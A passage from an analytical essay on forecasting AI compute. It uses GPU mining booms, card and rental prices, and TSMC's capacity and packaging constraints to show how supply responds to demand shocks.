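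Nvidia's estimate of $100–300 million and Peddie's of $500 million measure different things. Nvidia estimated its own receipts from miners. Peddie estimated the market value of both AMD's and Nvidia's cards, and included speculators who would resell to gamers. Peddie's estimate covered January to March, which overlaps with Nvidia's period by only one month. Peddie stressed that shops and resellers were keeping the price surge, so Nvidia's receipts would be lower than market value even for the same number of cards. If Nvidia received $400 for each card, its range corresponds to 250,000 to 750,000 cards.

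### Counting cards from the hashrate

Ethereum's hashrate provides a check that does not depend on any company's sales data. Late in the third wave the network was making about 874 trillion guesses a second (874 terahashes). Dividing by the speed of one card gives the number of cards, but the speed depends on the model. A midrange card from the 2017 boom, such as the RX 580, manages about 30 million guesses a second (30 megahashes), an RTX 3070 about 60, and an RTX 3080 up to about 100. If $H$ is the network's hashrate, $h$ the speed of an average card and $q$ the share of guesses that come from ASICs, the number of cards is

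$$N = \frac{H \times (1 - q)}{h}$$

The table gives the results in millions of cards. The highest ASIC share mentioned earlier is the 40% in EIP-1057. The top row is closest to Kiffer and colleagues' judgement that ASICs were not prominent.

| ASIC share of hashrate | 30 megahashes per card | 60 megahashes per card | 100 megahashes per card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29 | 15 | 9 |
| 20% | 23 | 12 | 7 |
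| 40% | 17 | 9 | 5 |

The hashrate is public and fairly accurate, so the more than fivefold range in the estimate comes entirely from uncertainty about which hardware miners were using. An average of 30 megahashes per second per card is too low after two years in which miners had bought RTX 30 cards in bulk, and 100 would require almost everyone to own a top model. An average near 60, with few ASICs, gives 12 to 15 million cards, and fewer if ASICs supplied more of the hashrate. Only part-time mining would raise the count. Three gamers who each mine for eight hours a night add as much hashrate as one card running all day, so the number of cards that did some mining was higher than $N$.

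This is a count of cards in use, whereas Nvidia and Peddie estimated purchases in a quarter. Changes in hashrate can be used to estimate purchases. CoinDesk reported in February 2021 that Ethereum's hashrate had grown 124% in a year, so at least 55% of the hashrate at the end of that year (1.24 divided by 2.24) came from hardware added during it, ignoring any gain from tuning old machines. Hashrate growth also understates purchases, because a miner who replaces an old card with one twice as fast buys a whole card but adds only half its hashrate.

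Kiffer and colleagues cite an estimate that Ethereum miners bought at least a tenth of the GPUs made between October 2020 and March 2022. If makers shipped 11.8 million graphics cards in each of those six quarters, a tenth is about 7 million, which fits a network of 12 to 15 million cards, about half of them recent. Peddie's figure of 700,000 a quarter would come to only 4.2 million over the same period, though miners' purchases surely varied from quarter to quarter. On this evidence, miners took something like 6–10% of all cards, a narrower range than anyone could have given in early 2021, and a much larger share of the models that gamers wanted most.

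### Cross-checking demand for AI chips

A forecaster of AI compute can compare the same three kinds of evidence: what sellers report, how much material went into making the chips, and how many chips are visibly in use. All three are available for AI chips today, but their quality varies widely.

Seller figures are good for Nvidia, though Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate of Blackwell chips was still 15% below Huang's count. They are poor for Google, whose TPUs began as chips for its own data centres and have no published price. Outsiders have to infer Google's numbers from the business of its suppliers, such as Broadcom.

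Data on physical inputs cover both Nvidia and Google, since every leading chip needs advanced packaging and nearly all need stacked memory. But Epoch AI's packaging estimates match JP Morgan's for Nvidia and fall well below them for Google. Sales and packaging data are therefore both weakest for Google, and packaging data help less in checking its sales than the Nvidia match would suggest. Data on physical inputs are better at revealing buyers nobody had counted. For example, no American company's sales would have revealed the Chinese stockpiling of memory.

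Observed use is the weakest of the three because AI computing has no public measurement comparable to the hashrate. Without one, nobody can confirm Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips are running and who uses them, which come largely from company statements and assumptions about installation times. Electricity use would be the nearest substitute, but a meter records a whole building. Converting its reading into a number of chips requires guessing which models are inside, just as converting hashrate into a number of graphics cards requires guessing which cards are mining.

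Cloud companies make it hard to tell who the chips are for, as card makers did during the mining booms. When a cloud company buys 100,000 chips, it may rent them to an AI developer on a long contract, use them to rank advertisements, or offer them by the hour to anyone, and Nvidia records the same sale in each case. Most of these chips do AI work, so a forecaster more often needs to know whose budget supports them and for how long.

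The growth calculation for 2017 can be adapted to answer part of that. If total purchases grow by a factor $g$ while one group's share of them rises from $s_0$ to $s_1$, everyone else's purchases grow by

$$g \times \frac{1 - s_1}{1 - s_0}$$

Epoch AI puts annual growth in additions at 2.5-fold. Suppose, for illustration, that the leading developers' share of purchases rose from 30% to 40% during the year. Their purchases would have grown 3.3-fold and everyone else's 2.1-fold. If the leading developers then bought the same amount the following year, while everyone else's purchases grew 2.1-fold again, total growth would drop from 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold.

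## Reading the price signals

In April 2021, Nvidia's list price for an RTX 3080 was $699, while buyers on eBay were paying an average of $2,246. The list price is closer to what a forecaster needs to convert Nvidia's revenue into a number of cards, while the eBay price shows how badly people wanted them. Forecasters of AI compute face the same choice among purchase prices, posted rents and contract rents.

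### List price and street price

A maker announces a list price at launch and seldom changes it, so the list price carries almost no information about scarcity. The street price is what buyers pay. Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023) collects the average prices of completed eBay sales that the site published through the third wave. The table gives these averages for two Nvidia cards. The January and February 2022 figures for the RTX 3080 come from TechPowerUp, which repeated them.

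| Period | RTX 3080 (list $699) | Multiple of list | RTX 3090 (list $1,499) | Multiple of list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March–13 April 2021 | $2,246 | 3.2 | $3,063 | 2.0 |
| 25 August–8 September 2021 | $1,666 | 2.4 | $2,620 | 1.7 |
| December 2021 | $1,783 | 2.6 | $2,918 | 1.9 |
| January 2022 | $1,613 | 2.3 | $2,609 | 1.7 |
| February 2022 | $1,440 | 2.1 | $2,341 | 1.6 |
| May 2022 | $899 | 1.3 | $1,438 | 1.0 |
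| June 2022 | $728 | 1.0 | $1,098 | 0.7 |

Of the four RTX 30 cards that Nvidia launched in 2020, the RTX 3060 Ti had the highest price multiple in April 2021, at 3.3, so the fourfold prices that AI Impacts reported for 2021 are too high as an average.

These averages come from a very small market. In that April fortnight eBay buyers spent about $6.5 million on recent cards, while Dow's total for the previous quarter works out to about $1.9 billion a fortnight. But in December 2021 Tom's Hardware found that prices elsewhere were mostly within 10–15% of eBay's. StockX, which resells only unused cards, averaged $1,661 for the RTX 3080 between June and early September 2021, almost the same as eBay's late-summer figure.

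Dividing Nvidia's revenue by the April eBay price would have given less than a third as many cards as dividing it by the list price. Even the list price would have produced too low a count, because it includes the card maker's parts and margin.

### Who kept the difference

Shops and resellers kept some of it, as Peddie noted at the time, and card makers did very well too. PC Partner, a Hong Kong company, makes cards under the Zotac and Inno3D brands. Its *Announcement of Final Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2021* gives a gross margin of 27.7%, up from 10.2% in 2020. It sold 11.5% more cards at an average price 97.3% higher, partly because it shifted towards more expensive models. Of its HK$7.7 billion in extra revenue, HK$3.5 billion became gross profit. The other HK$4.2 billion went to higher costs, so suppliers such as Nvidia and the memory makers were probably also getting more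 per card, through higher prices or more expensive models.

Other card makers had a similar year. According to DigiTimes (2021), Gigabyte's net profit roughly quadrupled from a year earlier in the first quarter of 2021, and MSI's reached a record.

A card maker with a high margin can order more processors, but it can't build a production line at TSMC or Samsung. Much of the money buyers paid above list price therefore went to firms that couldn't use it to expand the supply of processors.

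### Performance per dollar

Forecasts that start from buyers' budgets need a growth rate for performance per dollar. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) calculated this rate for the cheapest hardware per FLOPS, separately using release prices and the prices sellers were charging on Amazon, Newegg and eBay. FLOPS are floating-point operations per second, the usual measure of a GPU's speed.

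The cost of single-precision (32-bit) computing fell tenfold in about 12.5 years at release prices and about 17 years at street prices. The street-price series begins in 2011 and the release-price series in 2007, but starting both in 2011 only raises the release-price figure to 13.5 years. AI Impacts preferred the slower rate because people had actually paid the street prices.

Mining made surprisingly little difference to this result. When AI Impacts ended the street series in 2016, before the rise in prices that it attributed to miners, the answer was 16 years instead of 17. The full window closed in January 2020, well after that boom, and nine years of data diluted it. The half-precision (16-bit) series only began in 2015, and there the boom mattered more: ten years with it and eight without. (For the second case the study also gives a fall of 14% a year, which would take 15 years, so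 one of the two figures must be wrong.)

Estimates of GPU progress depend as much on which cards are included as on which prices are used. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price Performance* fitted a line through 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew tenfold in about eight years. For the best card of each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. Epoch AI merged two older datasets and does not state whether their prices are list or street. Performance figures can also be hard to compare. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), which uses release prices, criticises "Huang's law", a popular claim about the speed of GPU progress, for mixing 16-bit operations with much less capable 4-bit ones.

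A short calculation shows what happens when a window ends in a shortage. Suppose performance per dollar at list prices doubles every 2.46 years, or 33% a year. Suppose also that street prices equal list prices except in 2021, when they are 2.4 times as high, and in 2022, when they are 1.04 times as high. Those are the RTX 3080's multiples in late summer 2021 and June 2022. (To keep things simple, this ignores the 2017–18 boom.) With one observation a year and a straight line through the logarithms, the results are:

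| Prices and window | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| List, any window | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Street, 2016–2020 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Street, 2016–2021 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| Street, 2016–2022 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| Street, 2021–2022 | 206% | 0.6 years |

Someone forecasting from data that ended in 2021 would have expected performance per dollar to double over the next five years, when the underlying trend pointed to a fourfold rise. Adding a nearly normal year of data removes less than half of the error. Starting the data at the peak makes the forecast far worse, because the end of the shortage is then mistaken for technical progress.

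How fast AI chips appear to improve per dollar also depends on the period measured. Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* divides the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them. This ratio rose 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36–66%). But it rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. After three years, a fixed budget would buy 1.2 times as much performance at 6% annual growth, 3.3 times as much at 49%, and 8 times as much if the ratio doubled every year.

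Shortages hardly show up in this series because Epoch AI uses a single price for nearly every chip throughout. The exception is the H100, priced at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The jumps in the series come from product launches, so a window that ends just after a launch makes the trend look better than it is. A shift in spending towards Google's and Amazon's chips has the same effect, because Epoch AI prices them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, well below what an outside buyer would probably have to pay.

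### Coin prices and card prices

Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, modelled the resale market for cards in 2021. In this model, a card's price depends on its marginal buyer, the one who would drop out if it cost any more. If that buyer is a miner, competition pushes the price up until mining earns no profit:

$$C = a \times H \times E \times T$$

$C$ is the price of the card, $H$ its hashrate, $E$ the price of ether, $T$ the time the card will spend mining, and $a$ the ether earned per unit of hashrate per unit of time. With the other terms fixed, a 1% rise in the price of ether raises the card's price by 1%. If the marginal buyer is a gamer, the card costs more than a miner would pay and its price does not depend on ether's. So only the prices of the cards that are cheapest per unit of hashrate should follow the price of ether.

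Wilson tested this with 90 days of StockX prices, from June to the start of September 2021. The RTX 3080 and RTX 3060 Ti cost the least per megahash, about $17. When the price of ether rose 1%, the price of the RTX 3080 rose 0.22% on average and that of the RTX 3060 Ti rose 0.19%. The RTX 3070 and RTX 3090, which cost $17.85 and $19.05 per megahash, showed no statistically significant link to the price of ether. When Wilson extended the data to early December, the RTX 3080's response shrank to 0.15% and the RTX 3060 Ti's was no longer statistically significant.

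The pattern fits the hypothesis only loosely. Changes in ether's price explained about 8% of the daily variation in the RTX 3080's price. The margins of error are wide enough that the gap between the RTX 3060 Ti's 0.19 and the RTX 3070's 0.05 could be chance, and 0.22 is far below 1.

Part of the shortfall arises because more miners join when ether rises, which lowers $a$, as free entry predicts. $T$ was also shrinking as the Merge approached. In addition, Wilson compared prices on the same day, and card prices react slowly. In February 2022, Tom's Hardware called them a trailing indicator that never swung as much as coin prices. The link looks much stronger over months. Ether fell 79% between its November 2021 peak and June 2022, and the price of the RTX 3080 fell 59% between December and June, though factors other than mining also affected supply or demand in those months.

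The coin price alone can mislead, even over months. The RTX 3080 was about 20% cheaper in December 2021 than in April, although ether had just set a record. Mining profits per card had peaked in early 2021 and then dropped as the hashrate grew. By December, an RTX 3090 earned less than $6 a day and needed at least 486 days to pay for itself, but Ethereum's developers expected the Merge within about six months.

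### The Pearl boom of 2026

A smaller mining boom in the spring of 2026 had a precise starting date, which makes its effect on prices easier to isolate. Pearl is a blockchain that pays miners in a coin called PRL for multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up most of the computation in AI. Its promoters say that the mining also does useful AI work. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) found that the network accepts random matrices and that the leading mining program has no recognisable code for running AI models. It estimated that the network had computing power equal to 320,000 RTX 3090s. Miners were therefore competing with AI users for GPUs, as they had once competed with gamers.

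The price data come from vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out GPUs by the hour. Pearl's network started around March 2026, and a public version of the mining program came out on 15 May. The share of budget GPUs in use rose from about 57% to 94%, and their median rental price rose 38%.

Some of that increase might have happened anyway, because demand for AI was growing. Basu therefore used a difference-in-differences design, comparing the price change for budget cards (from the RTX 3060 to the A4000), which were exposed to mining, with the change for data-centre GPUs (the H100 and H200), which were much less exposed. Budget card prices rose 38%, against about 15% for the data-centre GPUs. Basu attributes the difference of 23 percentage points to mining. On about 2,000 budget machines at 15 cents an hour, that comes to roughly $600,000 a year.

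The subtraction is valid only if both groups' prices would have risen by the same percentage without mining, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. Basu supports it with six months of stable prices before the boom, but accepts that this is not proof. However, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, one-year contracts for H100 data-centre GPUs rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, while an RTX 3090 on vast.ai stayed at about 15 cents an hour. Contracts and hourly rentals are different markets, but the two groups' prices do not seem to have been moving together.

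If AI demand raised data-centre rents but did not affect budget cards, Basu subtracted too much and mining's effect was closer to 38 points. Miners were also using some H100s (about 3% of the machines Basu classified), which biases the estimate downward. The estimate would be too high if AI users who could not afford H100s happened to start switching to cheaper cards in May.

The 38% is uncertain. The five cards that Basu lists individually rose by 31% to 80%, an average of 49%. Basu dates the increase from Pearl's launch in one place and from the two weeks after 15 May in another. The RTX 3090 rose 31% on the first basis and 90% on the second. Basu gives no standard errors. Still, mining very probably raised rents, since prices that had been flat for months jumped within two weeks of the program's release. The 23 points is a rough guess at how much.

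The share of machines in use rose from 57% to 94%, an increase of 65%, while the price rose 38%, which gives a supply elasticity of about 1.7. Basu describes the result as "near-unit elasticity" after dividing the 37-point rise in use by the 38% rise in price, but elasticity compares percentage changes.

Both numbers describe owners renting out about 740 machines that they had already listed, which required no new manufacturing. With 94% rented, the same 2,000 machines could supply only about 6% more at any price, so the elasticity would drop towards zero until more hardware arrived. The study shows that a demand shock can use up idle capacity within weeks, but it contains no evidence on how quickly chipmakers respond. The extra rentals on vast.ai amounted to about 0.2% of the network, so most of the miners' hardware came from elsewhere. Basu mentions a miner who moved five RTX 5090s to Pearl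 from a service that rented them out for AI, which reduced the supply available to AI users.

### Rents for AI chips

The share of RTX 3090s in use on vast.ai rose from 57% to 77% in the weeks after Pearl's launch, while their price barely moved. The price jumped only when the share in use passed 95%. SemiAnalysis describes the same behaviour in the wider market for AI chips, where companies that rent out GPUs on demand leave their prices alone until they are nearly full or far too empty. The share of machines in use is therefore a better early sign of demand than the posted price.

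Most GPUs are rented under contracts of six months or longer, at privately negotiated prices. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual transactions. Its index for one-year H100 contracts fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, passed $2 by late January 2026 and reached $2.35 in March. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had signed two or three years earlier, when the chip was new. Blackwell chips were scarce too, and buyers paid Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on its spot market. SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in a busy market, but Epoch AI also found that prices rose, by about 30% in 2026.

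Prices in open listings are harder to interpret. On 31 May 2026 vast.ai had ten offers of H100s, according to Basu. The cheapest was $1.47 an hour and the median was $4.18, far above the March contract rate. Open listings include only machines that nobody has rented yet, and when nearly everything is in use, those tend to be the ones customers found too expensive. The median offer for an RTX 3090 that day was $0.34, while Basu gives $0.20 as its typical price after Pearl's launch.

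### Why rents can rise while the installed base grows

Analysts had expected H100 rents to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived, because the newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Epoch AI's figures for spending and performance per dollar imply that chipmakers sold about 2.8 times as much computing power in the last quarter of 2025 as a year earlier.

A rent depends on demand as well as supply. If supply grows by a factor $g$ while the rent changes by a factor $k$, the amount of compute that customers would have wanted at the old rent has grown by

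$$g \times k^{\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers cut their use when the rent goes up 1%. If the base was growing threefold a year, it grew 1.58-fold in the five months from October to March, while the H100 contract rent rose 1.38-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, demand was growing at a rate of about 4.4-fold a year. With an elasticity of 1, it was 6.5-fold. Rising rents are therefore compatible with very fast growth in supply, and a forecaster who read them as a sign that chip production had stalled would have been badly wrong.

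The one-year market also includes only the chips that the biggest customers haven't already taken. AI laboratories sign for clusters of tens of thousands of chips for four or five years, and in early 2026 they were also renewing their old H100 contracts, which kept those chips off the market. If the installed base grows from 10 million to 15 million H100e while the amount tied up in long contracts grows from 8 million to 13.5 million, the amount left for everyone else falls by 25%, from 2 million to 1.5 million, even though the base has grown by 50%.

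High rents can also accompany slower growth in compute supply. In early 2026, server memory prices were on course to reach four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their own prices by more than their costs had risen. According to SemiAnalysis, some companies responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters, which tightened the rental market further. A forecaster cannot distinguish this from a surge in demand by looking at rents alone, and has to check them against shipments.

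## Estimating how fast new supply arrives

Chip suppliers can respond to a surge in demand in several ways, but the quick ones add few chips. A distributor can sell its stock within days, while a new factory takes years to produce anything. Once a forecaster decides that a surge is real, they need a list of the possible responses, with estimates of how long each takes and how many chips it adds.

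The delays determine whether extra supply arrives while buyers still want it. If a foundry had started building a factory to supply miners in January 2017, when ether began to climb, the factory would probably have opened after the 2018 crash.

### Six responses in order of speed

The times in this table run from the decision to the first extra chips. The sizes refer to AI chips.

| Response | Time | Size |
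|---|---|---|
| Selling stock | Days to weeks | Less than a quarter's sales, once |
| Diverting chips between customers | Days for finished chips, about four months for wafers | About 11% at most while packaging is full |
| Restarting an older production line | Three to six months | The idle capacity, but nothing while packaging is full |
| Moving or converting tools | Several months to over a year | Small if the other line was busy |
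| Adding packaging lines | About a year | Capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025 |
| Building a factory | Two to three years, then one or two more to reach full output | About 7% of the 2025 supply of advanced wafers, for a plant making 20,000 a month |

Nvidia can add to supply by selling chips it has in stock, but it can run that stock down only once. It had $8.8 billion of finished products in stock in January 2026. If AI chips made up 70–80% of that, as Epoch AI assumes for the company's whole inventory, they were worth $6 billion to $7 billion at manufacturing cost. The memory alone in one B300 costs about $4,300, so the stock amounted to at most 1.6 million B300s, and far fewer after including the processor and packaging.

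Inventory totals for the whole industry are even less useful. At the end of 2017, when miners were buying out shops' stocks of graphics cards, the chip supply chain held a few more days of stock than normal for the season, according to TSMC's *Q4 2017 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018). Most of that stock was presumably other kinds of chips.

**Diverting chips.** Diverting chips increases the world's AI compute only when they come from some other use, not when one AI developer outbids another for GPUs. A finished phone processor cannot train a large model, so foundries have to divert wafers before they start processing them. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the wafers for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the sale, compared with ten or 12 weeks in Epoch's other estimates. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief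 executive C.C. Wei said that the company does not "play favorites" among its customers.

A chip company can add supply by restarting production of an older chip. In 2021, Nvidia sent card makers more processors for the RTX 2060, a card from 2019. Samsung was making the newest GeForce processors at the time, so TSMC's older production lines gave Nvidia a separate source. The added supply takes at least about three months to arrive, because a GPU takes that long to make. Restarting an older AI processor would help AI developers much less, because it would still need advanced packaging and stacked memory.

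A foundry can ship machines from one factory to another or convert a line to a newer process. Foundries name their processes in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones. A line produces less while it is being converted. Before TSMC converted 10-nanometre lines to its 7-nanometre process in 2018, it built up a stock of 10-nanometre wafers. In 2026 it was converting 5-nanometre tools to make 3-nanometre chips. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use versions of the 5-nanometre process, so some of the gain in next year's supply of AI chips may reduce this year's supply.

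**Adding packaging lines.** Packaging tools take about seven to nine months to arrive after they are ordered, and TSMC then has to install them and train staff. Epoch AI, drawing on SemiWiki and the research firm TrendForce, puts TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. The growth in 2025 was much closer to the doubling Dean had guessed than to the 1.6-fold expansion makers had planned.

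**Building a factory.** Wei repeatedly estimated in 2026 that building a factory takes two to three years and bringing it up to full output takes another one to two, for a total of three to five years. Developing a new process as well takes five to seven years, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

Foundries also get more wafers out of the same tools each year. Lora Ho, then TSMC's chief financial officer, said in the *Q1 2018 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2018) that this gain averages a mid-single-digit percentage a year across the company. It is larger for a new process and very small for an old one. TSMC achieves it in ordinary years too, so a forecaster whose baseline already includes it should not add it again as a response to high demand.

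### TSMC's decisions in 2017 and 2018

In 2017, bitcoin miners needed TSMC's wafers for ASICs, and ether miners needed them for GPUs. On TSMC's January 2018 call, Morgan Stanley analyst Charlie Chan recalled that the company had estimated its mining revenue at $350–400 million for July to September 2017. TSMC's growth figures imply total revenue of about $8.4 billion for that quarter, so mining accounted for 4–5%. Chan asked for a newer figure, but TSMC declined to give one.

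Chan also asked whether TSMC would expand for miners. Morris Chang, the company's founder and chairman, answered that TSMC would not add capacity "specifically for crypto", because the demand could be volatile. But he counted mining as high-performance computing, along with GPUs and AI chips, and said TSMC was definitely adding capacity for that category as a whole. Miners could therefore benefit from an expansion that TSMC justified by other customers' needs.

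By the April call, bitcoin had fallen from about $20,000 to $8,000. Wei, then co-chief executive, said TSMC would not increase capacity unless the demand was sustainable. His colleague Mark Liu said TSMC judged an expansion by the return on the capital invested. He said it would be very careful with a "spike demand" and would serve miners from whatever capacity it had available.

TSMC did open a factory early during the boom, in the Chinese city of Nanjing. It had broken ground there in July 2016, before the boom, and planned to make 20,000 wafers a month on its 16-nanometre process. In January 2018 it moved the start of production forward by a few months to May, citing strong demand for that process, and production began in April. The project took 21 months, a little less than Wei's two to three years, but it had the advantages of a mature process and tools that came mostly from TSMC's plants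 in Taiwan.

Even with those advantages, very strong demand brought the opening forward by only months. Moving tools had also become harder. When an analyst asked in April about expanding Nanjing further, Wei replied that TSMC was running at full capacity and could not move any equipment without losing output in Taiwan.

TSMC expanded its 28-nanometre capacity by 15–20% in 2017, according to a Citigroup analyst whose figure Wei did not dispute. Wei said TSMC had done so because customers could not get enough wafers. The shortage lasted until about the middle of the second quarter of 2018, but TSMC expected to have spare capacity in the second half of the year.

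Mining was only part of the reason. Liu said miners' orders had weakened on the 28-nanometre process, while their demand for newer processes was still very strong. Wei mainly blamed the fact that customers in general had moved to newer processes faster than TSMC expected. A forecaster watching the shortage in 2017 would have been right to expect a quick expansion, but customers did not use all of it.

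### The cut in capital spending in July 2018

In July 2018, TSMC reduced its planned capital spending for the year (on factories, tools and other long-lived equipment) from $11.5–12 billion to $10–10.5 billion. On the same call, it lowered its sales forecast because of weak demand from miners. The timing alone doesn't show that the mining crash caused the spending cut.

TSMC gave other reasons for much of the cut. *TSMC trims sales forecast, capex* (Clarke, 2018) reports that Ho attributed $600 million of it to needing fewer tools because of manufacturing efficiency, and about $200 million to a stronger dollar. The cut was $1.5 billion between the midpoints of the two ranges, so these reasons cover a little over half of it. Weaker mining may explain some of the other $700 million. The split should not be treated as exact, because TSMC had a reason to cite efficiency rather than admit that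 it had expected more customers.

Mining does not explain why TSMC's budget had been so high. Clarke dates the $11.5–12 billion range to the start of 2018, but TSMC set it in April. The January plan was $10.5–11 billion, about the same as the $10.9 billion it spent in 2017. In April TSMC added about $500 million for making masks (the stencils that carry a chip's pattern) and a $300 million deposit on a new kind of lithography machine needed for processes beyond 3 nanometres, neither of which was for miners.

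The July budget was about $500 million, or 5%, below the plan TSMC had made when mining was booming. Mining revenue rose and fell by hundreds of millions of dollars over those months, with little visible effect on how much TSMC built.

### The response to AI demand, 2023–26

AI developers have affected TSMC's spending far more than miners did, though the effect has been slow. The table gives TSMC's figures for both periods.

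| Year | Capital spending (billions of dollars) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10.9 | Spent |
| 2018 | 10.5–11, then 11.5–12, then 10–10.5 | Budgets of January, April and July |
| 2023 | About 30 | Spent |
| 2024 | 29.8 | Spent |
| 2025 | 40.9 | Spent |
| 2026 | 52–56, then 60–64 | Budgets of January and July |

The 2023 figure is the $101 billion that TSMC spent from 2023 to 2025 minus its spending in 2024 and 2025. The rush for H100s began in 2023, but TSMC spent no more in 2024 than in 2023. It was still able to expand packaging 2.6-fold in 2024 because packaging is cheap compared with making wafers. Packaging, testing, mask-making and other items together make up only 10–20% of the 2026 budget.

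Large increases in total spending began in 2025, and they will take years to produce chips. In January 2026, on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), an analyst asked Wei whether that year's budget would bring supply and demand into balance by 2027. Wei answered that since a factory takes two to three years to build, the money would contribute "almost none" in 2026 and a little in 2027, and was meant for 2028 and 2029. Until then, TSMC would rely on getting more output from its existing factories. If that schedule holds, most of the wafers from the new factories will arrive five or six years after the H100 rush, a gap more than twice as long as any of the mining booms.

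TSMC had not normally added capacity for a process once it reached its planned size, but in April 2026 it announced that it would do so for its 3-nanometre process because of demand from AI. It planned to start production at a new plant in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, at its second Arizona factory in the second half of that year, and at its second factory in Japan in 2028. In October it added another 3-nanometre plant in Tainan to its plans, with production starting in the first half of 2028, and moved the Arizona date to the third quarter of 2027, according to 张 (2026), *台积电法说会*, which includes a Chinese transcript of the call.

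The October plant will produce its first wafers 15 to 20 months after its announcement, and the earlier Tainan plant at most 14 months after its own. Both lead times are shorter than Wei's two to three years, probably because TSMC had prepared the sites, or begun building, before it told investors. A forecaster who measures lead times from announcements will therefore underestimate them, and will miss plants that are under way but not yet announced.

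TSMC had finished constructing its second Arizona factory by January 2026 and planned to install the tools that year. Even on the faster schedule, production will start at least 18 months after the building was finished. Foundries can shorten the wait for their next expansion by putting up buildings before they need them, but starting production in an empty building still takes a year and a half.

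TSMC's budget makes the coming increase in wafers look larger than it will be, for two reasons. Equipment for each thousand wafers of monthly capacity costs substantially more for the 2-nanometre process than for the 3-nanometre one, so part of the rise in spending adds no wafers. TSMC also has not spent the whole budget yet. It spent $11.1 billion, $15.7 billion and $13.8 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, a total of $40.6 billion, and needs to spend $19–23 billion in the last quarter to reach its budgeted range.

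TSMC is investing about the same share of its revenue as it did during the mining boom. In January 2018 Ho put capital spending at 30–35% of revenue, and in 2025 it was 34%. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports a forecast that would put the 2026 share at 34–36%. TSMC is building much more now mainly because its revenue has grown, while its caution about how much of that revenue to risk has hardly changed.

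### Finding the scarcest input

An AI chip needs a processor, packaging and memory, and a maker short of any one of them cannot finish it. Output is therefore the smallest of the numbers that the inputs allow:

$$Q = \min\left(\frac{W}{w}, \frac{P}{p}, \frac{M}{m}\right)$$

AI chipmakers can get amounts $W$, $P$ and $M$ of wafers, packaging capacity and memory, and each chip needs amounts $w$, $p$ and $m$ of them. Extra supply of an input raises output only if that input is the scarcest relative to what each chip needs.

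In Epoch AI's components model, packaging and memory were the main limits in 2025. This fits a separate Epoch AI estimate that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers (those made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes).

The 90% figures don't necessarily show scarcity, because hardly anyone else buys these inputs. Makers of stacked memory sell mostly to AI companies, so AI's share would be high even in a glut. Epoch AI also divides memory use by estimated sales, which leaves out any unused capacity. The packaging estimate is better evidence of scarcity because it divides by the amount TSMC could have packaged. Wei confirmed the shortage in July 2026, saying that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging method,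 EMIB-T, because it would let customers buy more of TSMC's wafers.

A high share does show that diverting supply from other buyers cannot add much. If the four designers took the 10% of packaging that other buyers use, their output would rise by about 11%. They have more room to divert wafers. They used roughly 400,000 of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers made for 2025, so they could double their purchases by taking 14% of what everyone else bought.

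The next table shows how much AI chip output each input would allow as suppliers expand, with 2025 output set at 100. It assumes that AI companies used exactly 90% of packaging and memory, that they can persuade other buyers to give up a quarter of their wafers, and that each chip continues to require the same amount of each input.

| Stage | Packaging allows | Memory allows | Wafers allow | Output |
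|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 111 | 111 | 283 | 111 |
| Packaging doubles | 222 | 111 | 283 | 111 |
| Memory doubles too | 222 | 222 | 283 | 222 |
| Both double again | 444 | 444 | 283 | 283 |

Doubling packaging alone would not raise output here, because memory limits it to 111. Once packaging and memory have both doubled twice, wafers become the limit, and further packaging lines would stand idle. At its 2025 growth rate, packaging capacity would double twice in a little over two years, so a forecaster who projected packaging growth for three years would get the first year or two about right and then overshoot.

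**Wafers** may run short sooner than the table suggests. AI chip designers are moving to the 3-nanometre process, where they compete with makers of expensive phones, while Epoch AI's 12% figure is an average over a wider group of processes. TSMC also said in July that software agents were increasing demand for ordinary processors (CPUs) in AI data centres, which are made on the same advanced lines. Wei called wafers the bottleneck in January and said the same of packaging six months later. Both statements can be true if some customers lack wafers and others lack packaging, or if TSMC has too little of both.

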